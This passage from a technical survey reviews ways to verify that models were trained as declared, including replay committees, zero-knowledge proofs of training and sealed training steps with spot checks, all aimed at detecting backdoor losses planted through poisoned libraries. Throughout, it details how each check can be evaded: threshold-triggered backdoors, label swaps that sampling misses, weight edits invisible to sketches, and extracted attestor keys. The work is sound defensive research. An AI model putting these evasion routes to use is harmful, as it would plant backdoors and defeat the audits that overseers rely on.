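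OVIG's success rate of 0% applies to intervals the committee opens. With a stride of 2,000, a million steps make 500 intervals, and the committee replays 25 of them, so an attack confined to one interval has a 95% chance of escaping detection. The deposit is supposed to deter such gambles. Under the paper's formula, with a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of a false rejection, every dollar the attacker hopes to gain from the backdoor requires about \$21 of additional deposit. This may work against a provider that cuts corners to save a few hundred dollars, but a backdoor worth \$1 million to the attacker would require a deposit of around \$21 million.

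The method is also limited to what Su and colleagues call gradient-visible deviations, which change the gradients by more than the limits allow. It doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's stored state. It assumes that most committee members are honest and that the owner sets the limits honestly. The members also see the training data.

### Which loss code the checker runs

Within these limits, OVIG has the best evidence of the three sampling methods for catching an added loss. But the committee replays the loss function that the owner published. If the owner is a hospital that unknowingly specified a poisoned library, the provider, the committee and whoever calibrates the limits all run the backdoor loss, so their gradients agree. The same tampered-reference problem defeats attestation.

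A replay could still expose some poisoned code. Code that activates a backdoor when the loss curve flattens needs the losses from earlier steps. A replay that starts from a saved checkpoint doesn't have them, so the backdoor may stay inactive and the replay may produce a clean step that doesn't match the recorded one. An attacker can avoid this by activating the backdoor whenever the current loss is below a fixed threshold, which works the same way in a replay.

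Replaying with different code is more dependable. The hospital could use the library's previous release, which would expose a backdoor that arrived with the latest update, but not an older one. It could also write its own version of the loss function, as Wen and colleagues did for their gradient check. This takes only a few lines for a standard loss such as cross-entropy, but more work for the specialised losses in large libraries. With either method, the results may no longer match bit for bit, so the hospital would again need a tolerance, calibrated on steps where it trusts both versions of the code.

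## Zero-knowledge proofs of training, 2023 to 2026

A checker needs the weights and the batch to replay a training step, but a hospital can't hand its patients' scans to an outsider, and a company may refuse to show its model to a regulator. A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the trainer prove cryptographically that it carried out a declared computation, without revealing anything else about the data or the model. The checker doesn't have to repeat the training or rely on a secret key inside a processor.

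Such a proof concerns a statement with a public part and a private part. For a training step, the public part might contain the loss function, the optimizer's rule, the learning rate, and commitments to the dataset, the old weights and the new weights. The private part, called the witness, contains the data, the weights and every intermediate result. The proof shows that the trainer knows a witness that fits the public part. If the statement is false, a cheating trainer has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. (According to Allen and colleagues, people who work on cryptocurrencies often call any short proof "zero-knowledge", even if it hides nothing.)

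### Turning a training step into equations

Most proof systems use whole numbers modulo a large prime (a finite field), so the trainer multiplies every weight and input by a fixed scale and rounds the result. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.50 becomes 50.

The one-weight replay example used a learning rate of 0.1, so its update rule is $10w' = 10w - g$, where $w$ and $w'$ are the old and new weights and $g$ is the gradient. After scaling, the honest step had $w = 50$, $g = 200$ and $w' = 30$, so both sides equal 300. The poisoned step ended at $w' = 35$, so the left side is 350 and the right side is 300. A complete training step becomes a very long list of equations like this one.

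Most of them come from matrix multiplication. Checking every entry of a product would take as much work as the multiplication itself, so many systems use the sumcheck protocol, which tests a random mixture of the entries. Suppose the trainer has committed to

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

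and wants to prove that $C = AB$. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

1. The checker picks random numbers $u = 2$ and $v = 3$. The trainer uses $u$ to mix the rows of $A$: $(1-u)$ times the top row plus $u$ times the bottom row is $(5, 6)$. Mixing the columns of $B$ with $v$ in the same way gives $(8, 10)$.
2. Mixing both the rows and the columns of $C$ gives 100. If $C = AB$, this must equal $5 \cdot 8 + 6 \cdot 10$, which it does.
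3. To prove that sum without showing its parts, the trainer sends the polynomial $g(t) = (5+t)(8+2t) = 2t^2 + 18t + 40$. It equals $5 \cdot 8$ at $t = 0$ and $6 \cdot 10$ at $t = 1$. The checker confirms that $g(0) + g(1) = 100$.
4. The checker picks another random number, $t = 4$, and calculates $g(4) = 144$, or 43 modulo 101. The trainer then opens the commitments to $A$ and $B$ at this point, which reveals one mixture of each matrix's entries, 9 and 16. Their product is also 43 modulo 101, so the checker accepts.

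Suppose the last entry of $C$ were 51. The mixture in step 2 would be 106, or 5 modulo 101, so the trainer would need a different polynomial with $g(0) + g(1) = 5$. Adding $6t$ to the true polynomial would achieve this, but the new polynomial would equal 67 at $t = 4$, while the commitments still give 43. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false polynomial would pass this test with probability at most 2 in 101. Real systems often use primes with more than 70 digits, which makes the chance negligible. They also mask the numbers the trainer sends, so even the mixtures stay secret.

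Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms. If every entry of $C$ were a sum of 1,024 products, the checker would need ten rounds.

### Lookup tables and commitments

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but a training step also uses functions such as exponentials and logarithms. For these functions, the trainer and the checker agree on a public table of all valid input-output pairs, and the trainer proves that every pair in the computation appears in the table. A table for ReLU on whole numbers from −2 to 2 would contain $(-2,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. A trainer who claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1 would need the pair $(-1,1)$, which isn't in the table.

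To avoid revealing which pairs it used, the trainer combines each pair into a single number with a random coefficient. Call the trainer's numbers $s_i$ and the table's numbers $t_j$, and let $m_j$ be how often the trainer used entry $j$. The checker picks a random $\beta$ and tests whether

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}.$$

If any $s_i$ is missing from the table, the two sides almost certainly differ.

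ReLU doesn't need a table. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the trainer commit to the absolute value $|h|$ of each input and a bit $b$, which is 1 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Three equations then cover both directions:

$$h = |h|(2b-1), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(h) = b\,|h|, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = b\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\, \mathrm{ReLU}(h)}.$$

Because the same bit appears in all three, the trainer can't let a value through in the forward pass and block its gradient in the backward pass.

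Commitments link the steps. The trainer commits to the dataset and the starting weights before training, and each proof shows that the batch came from that dataset. The commitment to the new weights becomes the starting point of the next step. In most recent systems, the trainer derives the "random" challenges by hashing all the earlier commitments, so the checker doesn't have to stay online.

### Where the loss enters

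In the five-operation classifier, the loss enters the proof through one equation,

$$N\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Z} = P - Y.$$

Lookup tables tie the predicted probabilities $P$ to the scores $Z$, and a commitment fixes the labels $Y$. The rest of the backward pass is matrix multiplication and ReLU. The proof doesn't need the loss value, because the weights depend only on the gradient of the loss. This would defeat the trick of Li, Zhou and colleagues, in which a hidden loss contributes to the gradient but cancels out of the displayed value.

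If a poisoned library adds a backdoor loss, it adds a gradient to every affected weight, so the recorded update no longer satisfies the declared equations and the trainer can't produce a valid proof. Replacing inputs or labels inside the loss function also fails, because the values wouldn't match the committed dataset. In this respect, a proof of training covers more than the trusted computational graph, which has no nodes for the data.

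All of this assumes that the declared statement describes an ordinary loss. If a conversion tool derives the statement from the library's code, the statement will include the backdoor loss, and the poisoned step will have a valid proof. As with attestation, someone has to check the reference. A hospital that wrote the cross-entropy equation by hand would discover the problem at the first poisoned step, when its software failed to produce a proof.

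### From logistic regression to language models

Some early systems proved only part of a training run. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that generate proofs for randomly chosen iterations. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Garg and colleagues produced the first practical proofs that a committed model came from a declared algorithm and a committed dataset in 2023. These proofs covered only logistic regression.

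Also in 2023, Sun and colleagues proved training steps for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. Each update took less than a second to prove, with batches of 64 images. Part of the speed comes from stacking similar operations. Training repeats the same kinds of matrix multiplication in every layer and at every step, and once the trainer has committed to all the intermediate values, the proof no longer depends on the order of the operations. One proof can therefore cover the whole stack, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

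Kaizen, a 2024 system, proves full gradient-descent steps for VGG-11, an image classifier of about the same size. Liang and colleagues put its proving time at 882 seconds per step, roughly a thousand times that of Sun and colleagues' system. The networks and proof methods differ too much to tell from these figures which design is better.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, moved on to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their system, now called VeriLoRA, proves steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

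$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so the two matrices together contain 65,536. The proof still has to cover the forward pass and the backward pass through the frozen layers.

Proving one step on a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds, depending on the model, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that the proving time alone is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For the slowest model, proving and commitments together took more than 13 minutes, so 1,000 such steps would take about nine days. Checking a proof took less than four seconds.

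Liao and colleagues say their proofs cover the entire fine-tuning step, but their pseudocode specifies a proof for every Transformer layer in both directions and for the weight update, and none for the line that computes the model's final output and the loss. If an implementation left that line unproved, a trainer could start the backward pass from the gradient of a different loss, and all the later checks would pass. Anyone relying on the system to detect a modified loss would need to confirm that the code proves this line.

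Xia and colleagues also list a newer system, VFT, that proves a LoRA step in 17 to 31 seconds on two to four GPUs, with inputs of 2,048 tokens. VFT can combine the proofs of all the steps into a single certificate for the run. They found no reported model size, so it's unclear how much of an improvement this is.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Additional time for commitments |
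|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | The training run | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | 600 s | 3,690 s |
| zkDL, 2023 | Each training step | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 s per step | Not listed separately |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Each training step | VGG-11, 10.1 million parameters | 882 s per step | 218 s |
| VeriLoRA, 2025 | Each LoRA step | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 s per step | 156–554 s |
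| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | The finished model's score on chosen texts | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s in total | 138–206 s |

### Proving a result instead of the training

The system that Liang and colleagues released in October 2026 avoids the cost of proving each step by proving nothing about the steps. The auditor first chooses an objective, such as the ordinary next-token loss, and a range of acceptable values. The trainer commits to the finished model. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts $S$, and the trainer proves that

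$$v = L(f_\theta(S)),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the committed model and $v$ is its score. Since the trainer can't change the model after seeing the texts, it can't tune the model to them. The cost is the same whether training took a hundred steps or a million.

The times in the table are sums of separate benchmarks, one for each type of operation, run on made-up numbers of the right dimensions. Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof for a real model. The same method gives an estimate of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters.

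This proof would not reveal an added loss term. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so the auditor would have to know the trigger already and include it in the test texts. The optimum-vicinity proof of Tan and colleagues limits how far the weights can be from the best ones for the declared loss, but a good score on a few texts does not.

The method is useful for other claims. A company that says it has fine-tuned a model on medical literature could prove, without releasing the model, that it has low loss on new medical texts.

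### Why proving is slow

Xia and colleagues measured six proof programs and the seven basic operations these rely on. They give four reasons for the slowness:

- **Large numbers.** AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long, and a GPU needs several smaller operations for each multiplication. Until recently, proof programs made no use of the tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that do most of the work in AI.
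- **A huge witness.** The proof has to account for every activation, gradient and table lookup. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the program allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fits on a GPU with 80 gigabytes only because the program handles one layer at a time.
- **Commitments to all of it.** In one type of system, committing to and proving a single polynomial with $2^{28}$ coefficients took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. The data came to only about 1.1 gigabytes.
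- **Moving data.** A large witness has to travel between the GPU and the computer's main memory, sometimes more than once. One 13-billion-parameter LoRA test ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished on one with 80 gigabytes.

No single operation takes up most of the time in every system, so hardware that speeds up one operation may help less than its makers suggest. If an operation takes 40% of the total time, making it ten times faster saves 36%, and something else becomes the bottleneck. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 hardware accelerators, of which only three had been tested on machine-learning models, all of them image networks.

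Opening the commitments to LoRA's frozen weights took nearly the same time for 64 tokens as for 2,048, so this step takes less time per token when the input is longer.

### The 500,000-fold estimate

Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs need about 500,000 times as much computation as the work they verify. They based this on zkLLM, a system that proves the output of trained language models and took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. They treated this as the time for one token and compared it with a benchmark in which the same model on the same type of GPU handled 668 tokens per second, or about 536,000 tokens in 803 seconds.

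But as Xia and colleagues point out, those 803 seconds covered a text of 2,048 tokens. That is 0.39 seconds per token, which reduces the estimate to about 260. This is probably too low, because the benchmark seems to measure how fast the model writes, and models read text much faster than they write it. VeriLoRA's factor of about a thousand is a better guide to the overhead of proving training, since it comes from actual training steps.

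Even a thousandfold overhead rules out proving every step of a large training run. Proving a \$100 million run would cost something like \$100 billion.

### A blueprint for the largest training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed reducing that overhead by proving only a sample of the work. They designed the method for an auditor checking whether a company is staying within declared limits, such as a maximum amount of computation. The method has four main parts.

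Before training, the company writes a machine-readable specification of one training step, including the model's layers, the optimizer, the order of additions and the random seeds. It publishes only a hash of the specification, along with commitments to the dataset and starting weights.

During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate tensors in every layer at every step, and the company publishes the hashes in a chain.

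The auditor installs network taps, which are devices that hash the traffic between machines. Without them, the company could publish a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. If a model is split across machines, a second forward pass for a backdoor loss would send extra data through the network, and the taps should record it. The taps can't observe traffic between GPUs inside one machine, and an attack that replaced inputs without a second forward pass would add no traffic.

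After the hashes are fixed, the auditor picks a step, a tensor and some random entries. The company loads its stored weights, reruns the step on its GPUs and gives the results to a proof program, which checks that each sampled value matches the published hash and follows from the specification.

VeriLoRA and zkDL prove a version of training that uses scaled whole numbers, whereas GPUs use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the GPU's actual calculation, including the rounding. This rules out the shortcut in sumcheck, because mixing the rows before multiplication produces different rounding from mixing them afterwards, and the checker would reject correct results. The proof program instead recalculates individual entries in full.

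They estimate about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, so an entry that sums 16,384 products, as many do in a model with 405 billion parameters, needs about 1.5 million equations. Proving every entry of one training step of such a model would take 1,024 GPUs about 170 years at the speed they assume. Sampling 4,605 entries from most matrix products would cut this to about seven hours, at a cost of \$14,000. A sample of that size is enough to catch almost any error that affects 1% of the entries.

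An added loss term usually changes nearly all the entries of a gradient, so even a few samples would expose it. A small change to the labels is harder to find. With 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the gradient $P - Y$ has 262 million entries, and swapping one label changes only two of them. A random sample of 4,605 entries would include one of the two about once in 28,000 attempts. Checking later calculations would not reveal the swap either, because they would follow correctly from the altered gradient. The auditor could catch it by checking the entry for the correct label of each token, which takes only 2,048 checks.

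Choosing which steps to check is a bigger limitation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe an example audit of a 100,000-step run. The audit costs about \$326,000 and includes 10,610 challenges, but only ten cover an entire step. If an attacker poisoned one step in ten, there is a 35% chance that all ten would miss the poisoned steps. The cheaper challenges, which test a single operation or a few layers, would help only if they happened to test an operation whose recorded result differed from the declared one.

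Faulty chips complicate the audit further. According to the blueprint, undetected hardware errors could occur between 100 and 1,000 times in a run of this size. A sampled step with such an error would fail its proof even if the company was honest, and an attacker could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults.

### Measurements and projections

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would slow training by 2 to 10%. This covers preparing a training run so that the company can prove parts of it later, but not generating the proofs. The figure isn't comparable to the estimate by Baker and colleagues, which was for proving a whole computation, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe theirs as about five orders of magnitude lower. The estimate by Baker and colleagues was also much too high.

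| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured, on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated, for an optimised hashing program |
| Total slowdown for a 405-billion-parameter model | About 2–10% | Projected from the two figures above |
| Equations per multiplication and addition | About 90 | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
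| Proving speed | 1 million equations per second per GPU | Assumed, and possibly optimistic |
| Time to a working proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast |

The forecast depends on 13 open problems. One is working out which network bytes correspond to which tensor, which is hard because the communication software has no stable public format. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which are common in the largest runs.

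Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the backward pass the riskiest problem and write that a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation with at least a million parameters "has never been demonstrated". As worded, this is wrong. Sun and colleagues proved forward and backward passes for a network with 10 million parameters in 2023 with zkDL, and Kaizen did so for a network of similar size in 2024. VeriLoRA's proofs cover gradients passed through models with billions of parameters, though it trains only small matrices inside them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention zkDL and VeriLoRA in the blueprint's review of earlier work.

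A more detailed passage in the blueprint limits the claim to full language models in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The earlier systems do not contradict this narrower claim, because they all use whole-number approximations. The open problem is therefore to prove a backward pass that matches the GPU's result bit for bit. The blueprint sets a transformer with a million parameters as the first target, and says a fundamental obstacle there would require redesigning the whole method.

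### A loss that the auditor can't see

Keeping the specification private protects the company's design. Baker and colleagues had named the lack of this protection as a weakness of earlier proofs. But privacy also hides the loss, so the auditor can't tell whether the specification includes a backdoor loss.

The public proof program rejects operations that aren't on its list, but a backdoor loss can be built from ordinary ones. The program also can't simply reject every specification with more than one loss term, because mixture-of-experts models often have a second term that spreads work evenly among the experts. The blueprint says that a future version should let companies declare this term.

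A mechanism in the blueprint could solve this. A company can commit to claims before training, such as staying below a compute limit or not using reinforcement learning, and then prove them without revealing the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't propose a claim about the loss, but a company could put its loss function in a separate section of the specification and prove that this section has the same hash as a public loss function that independent reviewers have approved. The proof would also have to show that no other part of the specification adds to the gradients.

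## Sealed training steps with spot checks, 2026

A hash of an approved loss function is useful only if something ties it to the training that took place. *Training Witnesses*, which Liu and Sharma released in September 2026, ties a training run to the hash of its entire training step, including the loss, the backward pass and the optimizer.

Liu and Sharma built the system for another purpose, to let researchers prove which data a model had trained on. Machine-learning conferences receive too many papers for anyone to check them all by retraining the models, with 60,000 at the ICLR conference alone in 2026. With such a proof, a researcher could show, for example, that a model had never seen the test questions. The system also has to check the code, because a record of the data is worthless if the trainer can use the code to feed in other data.

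The trainer's own program may be rigged, so a second program, the prover, runs beside it on the same machine and records the training. Part of the prover, the attestor, holds the secret keys. Anyone can then check the record on another computer, which Liu and Sharma call the verifier.

### Sealing the training step

The user marks the function that performs one training step. In PyTorch it might look like this:

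```
@proof.attest
def training_step(model, optimizer, batch):
    x, y = batch
    loss = library.compute_loss(model, x, y)
    proof.backward(loss)
    optimizer.step()
```

The system observes the operations in one such step and uses the framework's own export tool to turn them into a closed program $f$:

$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the optimizer's stored state and $d$ for the batch. The program has no other inputs, so it can't read a file or remember anything from earlier steps. The prover measures its size, signs it, and keeps it for later replays.

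The size matters because a program can contain data. A trainer who wanted to train on the test set without declaring it could store it in an array inside the marked function and train on part of it at every step. The recorded batches would still show no test data. According to JAX's *Handling of closed-over constants*, an array that a function uses without receiving it as an input becomes a constant, and exporting the function writes that constant into the program. The 60,000 pictures of clothing from the earlier tutorial would add about 47 megabytes, while a function in the JAX export documentation that applies a cosine 1,000 times takes up about 9 kilobytes.

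The limit has to apply to the exported file, not to the compiled program. JAX has an optional setting that keeps large constants out of compiled programs and passes them in at run time, but the setting doesn't do this for exports.

A size limit does not protect against a backdoor loss. A trigger of a few pixels and a target label take up only a few bytes, and a second forward pass adds operations but no stored data. Even the 250 poisoned samples that were enough to backdoor a language model, about 420,000 tokens, would fit in roughly a megabyte. The verifier has to rely on the program's hash and the replays to expose a modified loss.

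### What the prover records

At each step, the prover works in this order:

1. It commits to the current weights, the optimizer's state and the batch.
2. The trainer's code carries out the step, and the prover commits to the new weights and state.
3. The prover hashes these commitments together with the previous record and a secret, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, the step gets a check.
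4. For a check, the prover restores the old weights and state, runs the sealed program on the same batch, and compares the results.
5. It signs each part of the record and adds it to a chain.

The trainer's code in the second item can be a faster version of the sealed program, as long as it gives identical results.

The draw comes after the trainer commits to the new weights, so the trainer can't cheat only on steps that will go unchecked. Each secret works only once, which stops the trainer from trying several versions of a step until one avoids a check. Restarting the run doesn't help either, because the verifier registers one attempt per run ID and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

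Each record in the chain contains the hash of the previous record and the public key for the next one. If the trainer deleted record 500, the hash in record 501 would no longer match the record before it. The weights and state at the end of one step must also match those at the start of the next, so the trainer can't insert an undeclared update between them. The first record fixes the starting weights, the optimizer's initial state and the hash of the sealed program.

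The prover stores a secure hash of the batch and a series of rolling hashes, one for every run of $L$ tokens in it. For example, if the tokens are 3, 1, 4, 1, with $L = 3$, base 10 and modulus 97, the first three tokens give 314, which is 23 modulo 97, and the last three give 141, which is 44. The prover can calculate the second hash from the first with little computation, by dropping the 3, multiplying by 10 and adding the new token. Anyone with a passage of text can hash it in the same way and look for the hash in the record, which shows whether the model trained on that passage.

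### The parameter sketch

Storing all the weights at every step, as early replay schemes effectively required, would be far too slow. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, thin random matrix $Q$ and hash the much smaller result, which they call a sketch.

Consider a row of four weights, $(a, b, c, d)$, and a sketch of two numbers. Leaving out constant factors, the two numbers could be

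$$a + b + c + d \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3a + b - c - 3d.$$

If an attacker adds 1 to $a$ and subtracts 1 from $b$, the first number stays the same but the second rises by 2. Changing only one or two of the weights always changes at least one of the numbers, but changing three can leave both the same, as $(+1, -2, +1, 0)$ does.

The same holds in general. If the sketch keeps $l$ numbers per row, then almost any random choice of $Q$ guarantees that a change $\delta$ to a row satisfies

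$$\delta Q = 0, \;\; \delta \ne 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \delta \text{ alters at least } l + 1 \text{ weights}.$$

With 4,096 weights in a row and a sketch 1% as wide, $l$ is 41, so an invisible change must alter at least 42 weights in that row. During a replay, the prover also directly compares one randomly chosen weight. The more weights an attacker alters, the more likely this comparison is to catch an altered one.

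The optimizer's state has a different kind of hash, which combines its values with fresh random numbers over $T$ rounds. Two different states have the same hash with probability at most $2^{-T}$ (plus a negligible amount), or about one in a million for $T = 20$. The sketch can't use fresh secret numbers because a verifier must be able to recalculate it later from the finished model.

### What it costs

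A replay needs the weights and optimizer state from before the step, but training normally overwrites them to save memory. The prover copies the optimizer state to the computer's main memory while the forward pass runs. It can recover the old weights by subtracting the latest update from the new ones, so it doesn't copy them. Because of rounding, this subtraction doesn't always return the exact old weights, which could make an honest replay differ in the last digit, a possibility Liu and Sharma don't discuss.

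The prover can also copy the state only once every $N$ steps and, when it needs a step in between, replay forward from the last copy. If copying costs $\gamma$, replaying a step costs $\epsilon$, and the prover checks a share $p$ of the steps, the average cost per step is

$$\frac{\gamma}{N} + \frac{\epsilon p}{2}(N - 1).$$

If a copy costs a tenth as much as a replayed step and $p = 1\%$, copying every four or five steps reduces this cost from 10% of a step to 4%. (The paper's formula for the best interval does not quite match this expression, but gives nearly the same answer here.)

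The largest test trained a language model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two H100 GPUs. With 1% of steps checked, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. Liu and Sharma also tested a model with 1.03 billion parameters on two GPUs that each handled different data. These settings suit the method because GPUs that exchange a lot of data leave time for the copying to happen in the background. In a test on a single busy GPU, the share of its theoretical speed that training used fell by less than 3%.

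Re-running 1% of the steps should add only about 1% to the running time. Liu and Sharma attribute most of the overhead to copying the optimizer's state and writing the record. A user could therefore probably check 5% of the steps and add a few percentage points to the overhead. This would reduce the chance that 100 altered steps all avoid a check from 37% to 0.6%.

The verifier reads the record from beginning to end without storing all of it, so its memory use stays constant however long the run was. It doesn't repeat any training. The system therefore requires much less work from the verifier than the replay methods of 2021 to 2026, but the verifier has to trust the prover's account of its own replays.

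### How well it detects cheating

Most of the detection tests used a model with 100 million parameters. In one set, Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training sequences without declaring it, and the prover checked 1% of the steps. The system almost always detected changes in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, and the detection rates closely matched the theoretical ones. A statistical method that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published in 2023 is also fast, but it couldn't reliably detect added data.

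The system also caught random changes to the weights almost every time. In a harder test, an attacker trains honestly, reads the sketch's random matrices in the public record, and then edits the finished model. The attacker tries to change the model's output on one set of short texts while keeping the sketch and the output on the training texts unchanged. The sketch exposed every edited model that Liu and Sharma plotted.

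That result is a little surprising, because in one version they restricted the edits to directions that would leave the sketch unchanged in exact arithmetic. The detections presumably come from rounding, and an attacker who corrected for it might evade detection more often. This matters less for a model that the trainer releases through the system, because the record also contains an ordinary hash of the complete released model.

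None of the tests modified the loss function. A poisoned loss changes the update much as undeclared data does, so the replays should catch it about as often, as long as the sealed program contains the unpoisoned loss.

### The guarantee for a tampered loss

Liu and Sharma prove that if at least $k$ recorded steps don't follow the sealed program, the verifier accepts the run with probability at most

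$$\bar{\epsilon}^{\,k},$$

where $\bar{\epsilon}$ is an upper limit on the chance that a single bad step escapes. How strong this is depends on what the bad step changes.

Many optimizers keep a running average of past gradients, such as $m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g$. In the earlier one-weight example, the honest gradient was 2 and the backdoor loss lowered it to 1.5. If the average was 2 before the step, an honest step leaves it at 2, but the poisoned step changes it to 1.95. The replay compares the entire state with the recorded one, so any check of this step exposes the change. There is a 99% chance that the prover doesn't check this step, but a blind attack that altered thousands of steps would almost certainly fail.

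Plain stochastic gradient descent keeps no such average. Even with an optimizer that does, malicious code could wait until the optimizer has finished and then edit the weights, leaving the state as it should be. The prover then has only the sketch and the one randomly chosen weight to go on. In this case, the worst possible change escapes with probability up to about

$$1 - p \cdot \frac{l + 1}{|\Theta|},$$

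where $|\Theta|$ is the total number of weights. Suppose a model has 100 million weights in rows of 768, and the sketch keeps eight numbers per row. An attacker who alters nine weights in exactly the right proportions leaves the sketch unchanged, and the random comparison has a chance of 9 in 100 million of landing on one of them. Only one step in 100 gets a check at all. After a million altered steps, the theorem still allows a 99.9% chance of escaping.

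The published theorem uses this much weaker limit throughout because it covers every kind of cheating with one number. The 99% figure comes from an intermediate result and applies only when the optimizer's state changes.

In practice, detection should be far better than the worst case. A backdoor loss normally changes nearly every weight, so the sketch would almost certainly differ. An attacker could remove the part of the change that the sketch detects, but the rest would still alter most of the weights, and the random comparison would probably find an altered one. Either way, checking the step exposes the tampering, so the escape probability is close to 99% with plain gradient descent too. Nobody has shown whether an attacker could build a useful backdoor by changing nine weights at a time.

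### Hiding keys in software

The proof assumes that the attestor is secure, but the attestor runs on the machine of the person it is supposed to check. It uses white-box cryptography, which hides its keys and secrets inside deliberately confusing code. This is meant to stop even someone who can read and run every instruction from extracting the key.

The technique has a poor record. *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and colleagues, 2020) reports that in public contests in 2017 and 2019, attackers extracted the keys from every submitted program within days or weeks. Entrants in the WhibOx contest (2024) had to write programs that hide a signing key, which is closer to what the attestor needs. The most successful team of attackers broke 46 entries.

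A trainer who extracted the signing key could write a false record. A trainer who extracted only the secret behind the draw could also cheat, by preparing a poisoned step, calculating whether it would be checked, and running the honest step instead if so. One remedy would be for the verifier to choose which steps to check. Liu and Sharma's leaderboard already receives each record over the internet during training, so it could reply with a random number once the commitments have arrived.

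Liu and Sharma call their design a reasonable engineering compromise and don't claim that it is fully secure. They gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours. One agent's failure is weak evidence that the design is secure, because human specialists have broken similar protections.

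### Sharing a Python interpreter

The prover also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, because moving the data to a separate program would be slow. Any code in that interpreter can normally replace any function, including the prover's. The system therefore keeps copies of its own functions and the values they depend on, hashes their compiled code, and checks before each call that nothing has changed. It rejects functions that use risky features, such as running text as code or writing to global variables. It must load before the other modules it uses.

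Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort" and don't intend it to contain arbitrary malicious programs. This limitation is the more serious weakness for an honest hospital with a poisoned library, because the library's code runs in the same interpreter as the prover. Malware in one of the compromised LiteLLM releases of 2026 used Python's startup hooks, which run before a program imports anything, so similar malware could interfere with the prover before its protections were in place. The attacker would need to know that the victim used this system, but the system's code is available to study.

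### The zero-knowledge alternative

For the formal proof, Liu and Sharma assume a stronger way to secure the attestor, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. This is a general-purpose version of the proofs in the previous section. Instead of writing equations for one particular computation, the programmer writes ordinary code. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains the process. The zkVM runs the program one instruction at a time and records every intermediate value in a table. It then proves that each row follows the rules, for example that an addition instruction produced

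$$\text{result} = \text{first input} + \text{second input} \pmod{2^{32}}.$$

Proving every instruction is slow. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) tested 200 small, randomly generated C programs of up to 83 kilobytes. Compiling one inside a zkVM took between 57 and 979 seconds, with a median of 79. A training step on a large model often takes less than a second, so the zkVM could cover only the light work of hashing, drawing and comparing. The replay would still run on an ordinary GPU, and the zkVM's proof would not automatically show that the GPU's results were correct.

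A zkVM also hides a program's data from the verifier, but not from the person who runs it. The trainer could therefore read the secret that makes the draw unpredictable, unless the verifier supplied the randomness.

Compilers are a further risk because a zkVM proves the execution of compiled instructions, not of the source code that people review. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines cases where a compiler mistake leads to a valid proof for a program that nobody meant to run. Liu and Sharma implemented the white-box version, and their time and memory measurements apply only to that version.

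### A backdoor inside the sealed program

Suppose the hospital's library is poisoned before training starts, and `library.compute_loss` adds a backdoor loss from the first step. The export tool includes the extra operations in the sealed program. Every replay then computes the backdoor loss too and matches the recorded step, so the hospital gets a valid certificate for a backdoored model.

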